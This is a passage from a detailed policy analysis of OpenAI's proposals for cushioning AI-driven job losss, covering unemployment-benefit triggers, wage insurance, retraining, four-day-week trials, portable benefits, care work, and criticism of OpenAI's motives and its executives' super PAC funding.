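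A sensitive rule also gives false alarms. In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13%, up 0.53 percentage points from a low of 3.6%, but no recession followed. Part of the rise came from immigrants and other people starting to look for work, which raises the unemployment rate without anyone losing a job. Sahm's plan called for payments worth 0.7% of GDP in the first year, so if it had been law, the government would have automatically sent out about $200 billion. A higher threshold would make such mistakes rarer, but more people would run out of savings before help arrived.

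The law also needs a rule for missing data. A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, so no unemployment rate exists for that month and officials couldn't have calculated the usual average.

### Workers who never get hired

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for expanding benefits if employers adjust to AI mainly by not hiring, because the rate might then move very little. The estimate of missing white-collar jobs and the studies of young workers in occupations exposed to AI suggest that employers are adjusting this way.

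Suppose employers don't hire 500,000 young people they would have hired before AI. Half take other jobs, 30% go back to studying or stop looking, and 20% keep searching. Unemployment rises by only 100,000, or about 0.06 percentage points. With the same proportions, employers would have to not hire more than four million people before the rate rose by half a percentage point.

Even if the trigger worked, regular unemployment benefits would exclude anyone without recent wages on record. Anthropic has proposed monthly payments that would cover new entrants who can't find work after a documented search, as well as displaced workers whose benefits have run out. But these payments would start at around 10% unemployment, so the graduates in the example would get nothing until unemployment was high across the whole economy.

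Other statistics could give an earlier warning, but each has its own blind spot.

| Statistic | When it is available | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefits | Within a week | Jobs left unfilled, and people who don't claim |
| Unemployment rate | About a week after the month ends | People who take worse jobs, go back to studying or stop looking |
| Survey of job openings and hires | About five weeks after the month ends | Differences between occupations and age groups |
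| Employers' reports on AI job losses | Up to 60 days after the quarter ends | Cuts that employers blame on something else |
| Official estimates of jobs by occupation | About a year later | Sudden changes |

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would expand support when layoffs spike. New benefit claims would show a spike fastest, but they would miss the young people in the example. A trigger based on hiring would cover them, but it might already be active because hiring has stalled this year. Hiring also falls when fewer workers quit, since fewer jobs need filling, so this trigger could expand support for reasons unrelated to AI.

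The fourth row comes from a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, which Built In describes. Employers would have to report both layoffs and jobs left unfilled because of AI. A job lost on 1 January might not appear in a government report until 30 May. Employers would have a reason to underreport, as they would with a tax on AI layoffs.

Employers already have to report each new hire to their state within 20 days, so that officials can collect child support. Those records could show quickly whether hiring had fallen, but they don't include the person's occupation. Congress would also probably have to change the law before the records could be used this way. Online job advertisements show occupations, but some are for jobs that nobody intends to fill.

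The Progressive Policy Institute is working on "livelihood insurance" that would respond to broad changes in an occupation. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists it among 14 projects the company is funding. An occupation-based trigger could suit AI better than a purely local one. If 200,000 support workers across the country lost their jobs, national unemployment would rise by about 0.12 points, and the effect in most counties would be small. A factory closure, by contrast, can devastate a town without moving the national rate. A sensible law would probably need both national and local tests, and AEI's *AI Will Have a Major Impact on Labor Markets* argues for faster regional and local data.

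### The AEI-Urban commission

A commission hosted by AEI and the Urban Institute, another Washington research group, is trying to match statistics to policies. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, chair the commission. In September it named 20 commissioners from business, labour, government and academia, who will meet over the next year, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026).

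OpenAI, which is funding AEI's part of the work, says the commission will describe low, moderate and high levels of disruption and connect "observable indicators" to policy playbooks. The commission hasn't published its indicators or thresholds yet. Its recommendations could make a trigger more credible to both parties, but the playbooks would only be options for politicians, and nobody would receive a payment until Congress or a state acted on them.

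Anthropic has published a rough version of such a scheme, with different policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. The scheme would also track pay, underemployment, labour's share of income and how many people are working or looking for work, which could show that AI was hurting workers who still had jobs. But Anthropic sets no thresholds for these measures, so officials would have to decide what to do if unemployment was 4% while labour's share was at a record low, as it is today.

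### When the extra help stops

A single threshold could make the package start and stop repeatedly. If benefits rose at 5% unemployment, a drop from 5.0% to 4.9% could end the increase, and the next month's figure could restore it. The Extended Benefits program avoids this by staying on for at least 13 weeks once it starts and off for at least 13 weeks once it ends. But when it ends, people in the middle of a claim lose their remaining extra weeks. Reducing benefits gradually would be fairer to them but would cost more.

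A worse problem with rules based on changes in unemployment is that they end help even if unemployment stays high. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 7% and stays there. After a little more than a year, the lowest average in the Sahm formula is also 7%, so the result is zero. Extended Benefits would also end, though later, because it requires unemployment to be higher than in earlier years.

A threshold based on the level of unemployment would keep the benefits going, but a temporary programme could then last indefinitely. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) recommends different kinds of support for a short rise in unemployment and a permanent shortage of jobs. If the rise is short, the government should insure lost income and help people move to other sectors. If AI leaves the economy permanently short of jobs, the usual concern that benefits discourage work matters less. Nobody will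 know at the start which kind of job loss they are facing, so a law could require a review after, say, two years of high unemployment and continue the payments until Congress voted on a replacement.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance has the strongest American evidence of any proposal in OpenAI's package. The US provided it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the required training and instead receive up to half the difference between their old and new pay for two years. According to the Century Foundation, payments were capped at $10,000 and the new job could pay no more than $50,000.

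If the support worker were old enough and took a job at $33,000, she would qualify for half of her $12,000 annual loss, or $6,000 a year, though the cap would reduce her two-year total from $12,000 to $10,000. She would get nothing while unemployed, because the payment is meant to make a lower-paid job more attractive without making it more comfortable to stay out of work.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. The economists compared people just above and just below age 50, who were otherwise very similar. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could affect the results, so they subtracted the change at that age among workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance.

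Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Over the four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, while workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Together, the government's savings on unemployment benefits and its added tax revenue exceeded what it paid in wage insurance.

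These are large effects, but they apply to people who lost jobs at about 50. Wage insurance doesn't help a 22-year-old who has never earned a wage. Eligible workers also moved to new industries or better firms no more often than others, although supporters had hoped they would. Hyman and colleagues warn that results could change if the programme covered many more workers. If jobs are scarce, someone who accepts an offer quickly may take the job from another applicant.

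Earlier results from Canada and Germany were weaker. Canada offered 75% of the difference in pay, but people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. Germany made people apply before they started their new job, and take-up was low. A programme that starts only after a trigger could have similar problems, because workers may not have heard of it.

If wage insurance pays for itself, there is little reason to wait for mass unemployment before offering it. Anthropic includes it among policies that make sense at about 5% unemployment, while OpenAI would make it part of the triggered package. Anthropic's timing is better, since the insurance should work best while there are jobs to take. Robert Litan, who has made proposals of this kind since the 1980s, recently set out and costed a plan for AI-related job loss in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI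 era*.

### Retraining

The record of retraining is less clear. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared trade-assistance applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to stricter ones. Workers whose cases succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The yearly benefit had disappeared by the end of the decade, so the total gain is still a good result for people in their fifties but less impressive for someone with 30 years of work ahead.

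An intensive programme of this kind is expensive. The Century Foundation put average training costs under Trade Adjustment Assistance at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 for displaced workers in the main federal training programme. A randomised evaluation of the main programme by the research firm Mathematica, which Anthropic cites, found that career counselling and job-search help raised earnings modestly. Adding money for training produced no further measurable gain within 30 months.

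Short courses designed with particular employers have done much better in randomised trials. Many of these courses screen applicants, so their results may not apply to everyone who loses a job. OpenAI's vouchers would require workers to choose their own courses, which is difficult when nobody knows which occupations AI will change next. If a triggered programme ended quickly, someone could also lose support halfway through a two-year course. The OpenAI Foundation acknowledges that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed and says workers will probably need broader support.

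*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that, in Virginia, training and wage insurance might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance produces these effects sooner, and its payments can't exceed $10,000.

### Helping people whatever the cause

Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center, both Washington think tanks, argue that Congress should expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, without requiring anyone to prove that AI took their job. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the blueprint's adaptive safety nets but, on the same grounds, criticises OpenAI for aiming help at "industry-specific displacement", which it compares to the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

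That programme required groups of workers to apply to the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had contributed to their layoffs. It stopped accepting new groups in 2022. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, and that any response to AI should make speed a priority.

Proving that AI was responsible would be even harder. Suppose the retailer replaces one support worker with an AI agent and lays off another because customers have moved to a cheaper rival that uses AI. A third worker loses her job because sales are weak. All three have the same rent to pay, but a programme for workers displaced by AI would clearly cover only the first. The second worker's claim could be in dispute for years, and the third worker would be excluded.

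Predictions about which jobs AI will replace are also a bad guide to who needs help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Demand for radiologists has grown since then, so special subsidies for them would have gone to the wrong group. The article says the US doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise proposes support for people who lose a job "for any reason".

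The argument is convincing for individual eligibility and also applies to the trigger. In its newsletter, OpenAI says support should expand when "AI-driven disruption" passes a threshold. If officials had to prove that AI caused a rise in unemployment, the recession could end before economists agreed on the cause. Total unemployment is easier to defend as a trigger, and Casar's token-tax bill already uses a measure of it to set tax rates.

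Helping everyone still leaves the question of how long benefits should last. Unemployment insurance is designed for people who need time to find a similar job. Someone whose whole occupation is disappearing may need several years and a new skill, but giving every unemployed person that much help would be very expensive. Congress could offer longer support to anyone who had been out of work for a year, which would target the people having the most difficulty without requiring them to prove the cause.

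### What it would cost

OpenAI gives no cost estimate for the package. The table shows the yearly cost of unemployment benefits at $450 a week, roughly the recent average, for a labour force of 170 million.

| Unemployment rate | If 25% of the unemployed receive benefits | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 6.0% | $60 billion | $119 billion |
| 8.5% | $85 billion | $169 billion |
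| 10.0% | $99 billion | $199 billion |

Extending the existing programme to twice as many people would cost as much as a doubling of unemployment. If the weekly benefit also rose by half, the programme would cost almost $300 billion a year at 10% unemployment. The government would recover some of this money through taxes and through spending that kept other people in work. Cash payments and training would add to the cost.

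Employers fund regular unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, so, like Social Security, the programme would lose revenue if software replaced paid workers. The federal tax applies only to the first $7,000 of wages and usually costs employers $42 a year per worker. States charge more, and raise a company's rate after its former workers claim benefits. This is in effect a small tax on layoffs, but a company that replaces most of its staff pays the higher rate on fewer people. Companies also pay nothing extra for jobs they never fill. Third Way wants to update these employer taxes, but a large expansion of benefits would almost certainly need money from general revenue as well.

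In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm object that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle. Anthropic concludes instead that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession or the pandemic, and that they helped families keep up essential spending. Jobs were scarce in both periods, so generous benefits might discourage work more if they were triggered by mistake in a strong labour market.

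### Who could switch it off

Congress could repeal a trigger or raise its threshold before it was needed. In 1981 it abolished the national trigger for Extended Benefits and made the state triggers harder to reach. Unemployment then rose to 10.8% by the end of 1982. SNAP has exemptions that let jobless adults keep benefits for longer in places with few jobs, but in 2025 Congress restricted them mostly to areas with unemployment above 10%.

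Governors could end payments too if states ran the programme. In the summer of 2021, 26 states withdrew early from some or all of the extra federal unemployment benefits. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared people who were receiving benefits that April in states that withdrew and states that didn't. Withdrawal raised employment by 4.4 percentage points. But average benefits fell by $278 a week while earnings rose by only $14, and people cut their spending by $145 a week. Full federal funding would remove one reason for states to refuse the money, but these governors refused benefits that cost their states nothing.

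The president could also pressure the agency that produces the statistic. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, though there was no evidence that she had manipulated the figures. A trigger worth tens of billions of dollars would give any president a stronger reason to care who held that job. Basing the trigger on several statistics, including states' own counts of benefit claims, would make it harder to influence.

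Today, supporters of extra benefits need a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature before anyone is paid. A trigger with permanent funding would start the payments automatically. A later Congress could still change the law, but opponents would need the same majorities and signature to stop the payments, at a time when millions of people were relying on them.

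## Shorter hours and benefits that follow the worker

OpenAI proposes adaptive safety nets for people who lose their jobs and efficiency dividends for those who keep them. The dividends would turn employers' savings from AI into "durable improvements in workers' benefits", as quoted by CFO Dive. Employers could put more into retirement accounts, pay a larger share of health costs, or subsidise care for employees' children and ageing parents. Besides the 32-hour pilots, OpenAI also suggests "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*.

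This dividend has little in common with the citizen dividend except the name. Employers would pay it voluntarily. OpenAI asks governments only to offer them incentives, so someone whose company ignored the offer would get nothing and have no claim to the money.

### Doing 40 hours' work in 32

Campaigners call the usual model of the four-day week "100–80–100". *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* explains that employees do 100% of their previous work in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay. Working 40 hours over four longer days doesn't count, because it doesn't reduce total hours.

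To maintain the same output in a 32-hour week, someone who handles 40 enquiries in 40 hours would have to handle 1.25 an hour instead of one. A 20% cut in hours therefore needs a 25% rise in hourly output. If hourly output rose by only 10%, weekly output would fall by 12% and, with weekly pay unchanged, the labour cost of each enquiry would rise by almost 14%.

The table shows how long the whole economy would need at two rates of productivity growth, the past year's 2.4% and the third quarter's unusually fast 4.9% annual rate.

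| New working week | Extra output per hour needed | Years at 2.4% | Years at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 hours | 5.3% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 36 hours | 11.1% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 35 hours | 14.3% | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 32 hours | 25.0% | 9.4 | 4.7 |

These times hold only if workers receive the whole gain and take all of it as time off, and they have been getting much less. A 32-hour week at the same real weekly pay requires a 25% rise in real hourly pay, which grew by 0.7% last year. At that rate, the rise would take 32 years.

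Some teams could reach a four-day week much sooner than the average. If AI agents took over a fifth of an office's work, the staff could have Fridays off right away. But the Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, and that was before companies had capable agents.

### What the trials found

The largest study of the four-day week appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in July 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and two colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the US. Each organisation first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Employees answered questions about their well-being shortly before the four-day week started and again six months later. The researchers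 compared them with about 290 people at 12 other companies, according to HealthDay.

Burnout fell in the trial companies, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while the comparison group showed none of these changes. People whose hours fell most improved most, and the gains were still there after a year. But *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that average hours fell by only about five a week. Someone who went from 40 hours to 35 would need to produce 14% more per hour to keep the same output, compared with 25% more for a 32-hour week.

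The study is good evidence that shorter hours made these employees feel better, but much weaker evidence that companies can keep up their output, because Fan and her colleagues didn't analyse company-wide productivity. Employees did rate themselves as more capable at work, but those who wanted to keep the shorter hours had a reason to rate themselves highly. More than 90% of the companies kept the new schedule, so their managers probably saw no serious damage. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had also improved, though she cautioned that seasonal changes or wider trends might be responsible.

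All the companies had volunteered, presumably because they thought a four-day week would work for them. The comparison companies had also shown interest but then decided against it, some perhaps because they foresaw problems. Most of the participating organisations were nonprofits or sold professional services, and most of the employees had degrees. The results may not apply to factories that run around the clock, which have fewer meetings to cancel.

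Britain's 2022 pilot had the same problem and no comparison group. In *The Results Are In*, Lewis, Stronge and colleagues (2023) compared results from before and during a six-month trial at 61 organisations, which had about 2,900 workers. By the end, 71% of employees had less burnout, resignations had dropped by 57%, and 56 organisations were continuing. Schor and Fan also worked on this pilot, and the larger study probably includes many of the same companies, so neither study independently confirms the other.

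The organisations kept such different records that Lewis and his colleagues had no common measure of productivity, so they used revenue. Among the organisations that supplied figures, revenue rose by 1.4% over the trial. British consumer prices rose by about 4% in those months, so sales may have fallen slightly after inflation. Revenue was 35% higher than in similar periods in earlier years, but some of that was probably recovery from the pandemic.

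A year later, at least 54 of the 61 organisations still had the shorter week, and 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Autonomy is a research group that helped to organise the pilot and supports shorter hours. In its interviews, staff who got the day off only if they met certain targets found it harder to plan how to use it. OpenAI's pilots would also depend on keeping output and service constant, so employees might not know until late whether they would get the extra day off.

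Other evidence is more mixed. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of shorter hours at full pay, only two of which assigned workplaces at random. Every study that measured work–life balance found some improvement, but just 58% of those that measured general health and well-being did. One of the least encouraging results came from France, where the government cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 rather than relying on companies to volunteer. In a study of more than 11,000 gas and electricity workers there, the manual workers rated their health as worse afterwards.

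OpenAI's proposed incentives could help produce better evidence. Fan suggests that governments offer tax credits to companies that agree to let a lottery decide whether they shorten their hours. If 200 companies applied, the lottery could choose 100 to start now and make the others wait a year. The results still wouldn't apply to companies that never wanted a shorter week, but they would show how much of the improvement came from the shorter week itself.

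### Why an employer would share

Suppose AI costing $20,000 a year takes over a fifth of the enquiries at the retailer with ten support staff. The retailer could dismiss two people and save $96,885 a year in wages and payroll tax, or it could give all ten a four-day week on full pay and save nothing on wages. To make up the difference, the government would have to pay the retailer about $9,700 a year per worker.

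The retailer would recover some of that money if fewer people quit. If three of the ten normally quit each year and each replacement costs $10,000, a 57% drop in resignations would save about $17,000, leaving roughly $80,000 for the incentive to cover.

Without a large subsidy, employers share gains mainly when they would otherwise lose staff, face a strike or break the law. In the years after the pandemic, many companies struggled to recruit, and giving staff Fridays off was a cheap way to attract them. Hiring has since stalled. AI also weakens workers' bargaining position most in the jobs where it can do most of the work, which are also the jobs with the largest savings to share.

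Unions can bargain for time off, but they represent only about 6% of private-sector workers in the US. The United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay during its 2023 strike and settled without it. Autonomy's *The UK’s four-day week pilot one year on* includes the example of the carmaker Lamborghini, where Italian unions won a 2023 agreement that gave production workers between 22 and 31 more days off a year, depending on their shifts. Lamborghini sells expensive cars with large profit margins, so it could afford this more easily than most manufacturers.

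OpenAI wants employees to have a formal say over AI so they can help choose which tasks it takes over first, such as dangerous or repetitive ones, according to The Decoder. This would be useful, but it would not give anyone a right to part of the savings.

A law could create such a right. The *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a 2024 bill that would have lowered the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting weekly pay to match. A support worker on $865 a week would have earned the same for 32 hours. If her employer still wanted 40, she would have earned time and a half for the last eight, bringing her weekly pay to about $1,189, 37.5% more than before.

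Critics said companies would have to hire more people or lose productivity (Fortune, 2024). The bill would also have raised the cost of an hour's work by 25%, giving employers another reason to replace people with software. It covered only workers who qualify for overtime, so it would have missed many salaried professionals whose work AI can do. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) described the proposal as unlikely to get far in Congress, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

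Casar's token tax and Sanders's wealth fund, both introduced in 2026, would raise money from AI companies without requiring other employers to share their savings with staff. OpenAI has also given shorter hours less attention since April. Its June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) includes portable benefits, tax changes, wealth funds and adaptive safety nets, but not efficiency dividends or the four-day week. The agenda isn't meant to be exhaustive, so OpenAI may not have changed its mind.

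OpenAI doesn't seem to have adopted a four-day week itself. In August, TechSpot reported a BBC interview with a former employee who said the company hadn't tried one while they were there, and described weekend work and regular crisis meetings. This is one person's account, but it fits the incentives of a company racing its competitors, which gains more by using the time AI saves for extra work than by giving it to employees as time off.

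Office staff at profitable companies that want to keep them are the most likely to get a shorter week. A shop assistant who works 25 hours a week is already below 32 and may want more hours. Nurses, bus drivers and security guards can't do five days' work in four, because the employer needs someone there the whole time. In a Swedish trial that Utzet and colleagues include, nursing-home staff went from eight hours a day to six, and the home had to hire extra people to cover the gaps.

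OpenAI's version wouldn't help young people who can't find a first job, because a company that maintains its output with the same staff has no vacancies. A compulsory cut in hours might create some jobs for them by forcing some employers to hire.

### Who pays for portable benefits

In the US, losing a job often means losing health insurance. A worker can usually keep the employer's plan for 18 months but must pay the full price, which averaged almost $27,000 for a family plan in 2025. Under OpenAI's proposal for portable benefits, workers would no longer lose their insurance when they lose their jobs.

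Benefits could follow the worker through an account she owns, with every employer or client adding a share of what it pays her. Suppose a freelance designer earns $30,000 from one client, $15,000 from a second and $5,000 from a third. If each client contributed 5%, they would pay in $1,500, $750 and $250. The total of $2,500 would cover about a quarter of the average health insurance premium for a single person, which was about $9,300 in 2025.

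If the largest client replaced her with AI, her contributions would fall to $1,000. If all three did, she would keep the account, but nobody would be paying into it. Someone else would have to fund it, and OpenAI doesn't say who. Taxpayers could fund the accounts of people without work, or customers could pay through a surcharge. Since 1999, New York has used a small surcharge on each fare to insure drivers of hired cars against injuries at work.

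State experiments have been modest. In Pennsylvania, the delivery company DoorDash began a pilot in 2024 that put 4% of couriers' pre-tip earnings into accounts for benefits. A courier who earned $10,000 before tips got $400, less than a twentieth of the price of an individual health plan. The pilot could show whether couriers would use such an account, but payments that small can't replace an employer's benefits.

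Oregon has a larger programme for retirement savings. Workers whose employers offer no plan have 5% of their pay put into an account unless they opt out, and they keep the account when they change jobs. The employer contributes nothing. John Chalmers and colleagues found that the average balance was $754 in April 2020, less than three years after the programme began. Automatic enrolment got people saving, but low-paid workers who frequently change jobs don't have much to save.

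In 2023 Utah passed a law that lets companies contribute to contractors' benefits without courts counting the contributions as evidence that the contractors are employees. Companies say they had avoided contributing because of that legal risk. Unions worry that companies will offer a few hundred dollars in place of the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance that employees get. Losing unemployment insurance would be especially serious under OpenAI's plan, which would deliver much of the extra help in a crisis through that insurance.

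Portable benefits are also in tension with efficiency dividends. If companies spent their AI savings on better health plans, as OpenAI suggests, their employees would lose more by leaving. Paying into accounts that workers own would avoid this problem, but employers would have less reason to contribute, because benefits that workers can take with them do less to keep staff.

### Moving into care work

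OpenAI suggests work in the "care and connection economy" for people whose jobs disappear. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* lists this as childcare, eldercare, education, healthcare and community services. AI would reduce the paperwork, and people would do the work that depends on human contact. There is demand for this work because the population is ageing and families already struggle to find carers.

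Pay is the main difficulty. Home health and personal care aides typically earned about $35,000 a year in 2024, so a support worker who left a $45,000 job for this work would take a pay cut of about 22%. Brookings, which wants to keep people in teaching and care, points out that these professions have long had poor working conditions. If many displaced office workers looked for care jobs, they could push wages down further.

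Better pay for carers would mostly require public money, since many families can't afford to pay more. Medicaid is the largest funder of long-term care, and Congress cut it in 2025. Retraining people for care work without increasing public funding would add more applicants than jobs.

Unpaid carers could combine OpenAI's "family benefit" with part-time work, study or starting a business, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gives no amount and doesn't say who would qualify. AARP, which represents older people, counts about 63 million Americans who care for an adult, or for a child with an illness or disability. Paying each of them $200 a month would cost about $150 billion a year, without covering parents of healthy children.

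PERI, an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has a more concrete plan that combines universal child care, paid family and medical leave, support for long-term care and a monthly allowance for children. A nursery place allows a mother to take or keep a job, while $200 a month helps with the bills but doesn't buy enough child care for her to work.

Women would probably receive most of a caregiving benefit, because they do most of the unpaid care. Several of the studies that Utzet and colleagues reviewed found that when working hours were cut, women spent some of the freed time on more housework and caring, while men's share rose only slightly. A cash benefit would give women some money for this work, but it could also make it easier for families to leave the work to them.

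## OpenAI's own interest in the proposals

OpenAI has money at stake in most of the measures it proposes. It would owe some of the taxes, it might have to give shares to the wealth fund, and it sells the AI that it wants governments to make cheap and widely available. Critics on the left and the right raised this conflict of interest within days of the blueprint's release. Some doubted that OpenAI was sincere, while others thought the policies would do harm even if it was.

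### Doubts about the company's motives

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He seems to have meant that OpenAI could talk about a new social contract while opposing the AI laws that legislators were considering. He wrote that changes this large need heavy political work and will not simply emerge. He would have preferred the AI industry to use its lobbyists and campaign money to support them.

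Tech Policy Press called the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". Its best evidence is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to undergo outside audits and report incidents, and would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. The paper now recommends audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Tech Policy Press concedes that OpenAI may have objected only to the details or to a state making the rules. The bill also had nothing to do with taxes or benefits, so it is weaker evidence about the economic proposals.

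Some of those proposals would bring OpenAI customers. Tech Policy Press calls help for workers who start AI-based businesses "a product pitch, not a policy". The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* makes a similar point about cheap access to AI, which would help poorer users but also create more potential subscribers. Tech Policy Press also objects that a wealth fund full of AI shares would tie social programmes to the industry's success.

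The New Republic mainly criticises the paper's timing. It calls the paper a "convenient artifact" for OpenAI to point to if Democrats won the November midterm elections, and doubts that the company's lobbyists will ever push for social programmes. However, Altman discussed public stakes in AI companies with Trump's officials as well as with Sanders. UNN's *OpenAI предлагает передать администрации Трампа 5% акций*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, describes the 5% stake as a way to win the Trump administration's support. OpenAI seems to want support from both parties, not just Democrats, which is still a self-interested motive.

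A higher tax on capital gains would raise the same amount of money even if every charge about motive were true. The charges matter more for predicting what OpenAI will do when Congress considers such a tax.

### Objections to the policies themselves

Nicastro, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, says little about OpenAI's motives. He thinks the blueprint is full of "old—and failed—ideas" about central planning and redistribution. He cites Cato Institute research that links higher corporate tax rates to less research spending and fewer patents, and argues that higher capital gains taxes discourage investment in start-ups. If he is right, Congress should reject these taxes even if OpenAI is sincere.

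An association doesn't prove that the taxes caused the drop in research. The damage also depends on a tax's design, since one that falls only on above-normal returns discourages much less investment. "Central planning" is a poor description of most of the proposals. Unemployment benefits and a higher tax rate leave companies free to decide what to produce. The wealth fund comes closest, because officials could choose which companies to support, but they would have little choice if the fund bought a stake in every listed company.

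Nicastro also likes parts of the paper. He agrees that tying health insurance to a job makes it harder for people to change employers, and he supports portable benefits, simpler paperwork for new businesses and a bigger electricity grid, all of which would cost OpenAI little.

Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the ideas on paper but that few of them were new. She had attended nine Senate policy forums in 2023 and 2024 where, by her account, people had already said all of it. She thought the proposals lacked a way to carry the ideas out. They give no tax rate, fund size or benefit threshold, which supports her criticism.

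### The case for taking OpenAI seriously

Gardels argues that OpenAI filled a gap that politicians had left. He calls the blueprint more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced, though he tells readers to be wary of any technology company's self-interest.

The gap was smaller than he suggests, because Bruenig's wealth fund, Sahm's automatic payments and Sanders's 32-hour week all came before OpenAI's proposals. OpenAI mostly drew attention to these ideas. It also helped Sanders by giving him a line to quote in his wealth fund bill, although he wants far more from the company than it is willing to give.

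OpenAI also admitted things it would probably have left out of a pure advertisement. It named itself among the firms where the gains from AI could concentrate, and Altman said some of the ideas would turn out to be bad. These admissions required no sacrifice from the company, but they make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the problem later.

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the debate and that its proposals would leave it a good deal of freedom under rules it had helped to write. She didn't think this was a reason to ignore the paper, because she thought governments were behind, but she wanted other people to finish the conversation OpenAI had started.

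### Leading the Future

Political spending is a better test of motives than a policy paper because it costs money. The most important group is Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates.

Leading the Future had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Nearly all of it came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor that gave $50 million.

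WYSU (2026) quotes Leading the Future's mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the US in AI. Opponents of higher capital taxes use similar language, but the group has focused on who regulates AI. It told Axios, in *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), that its main goal was to elect candidates from both parties who want a federal AI policy instead of separate state rules. Its spending is therefore much better evidence of its donors' views on regulation than of their views on taxes.

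OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes part of this account. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, advised on setting up the super PAC. Goldman reported that his team wrote the blueprint. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group called Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane was not currently involved.

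Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. If so, the company's statement about its own money is accurate, but someone inside the operation still thought of OpenAI as a backer. Politicians whom the group attacks could easily make the same assumption.

OpenAI employees unhappy about the super PAC pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that the group had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had said he and his wife would donate another $25 million this year. Seven employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. Guardrails Alliance says pressure from inside and outside OpenAI changed Brockman's mind. The May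 meeting may have helped, but the employees announced their donations only in July, after he had decided.

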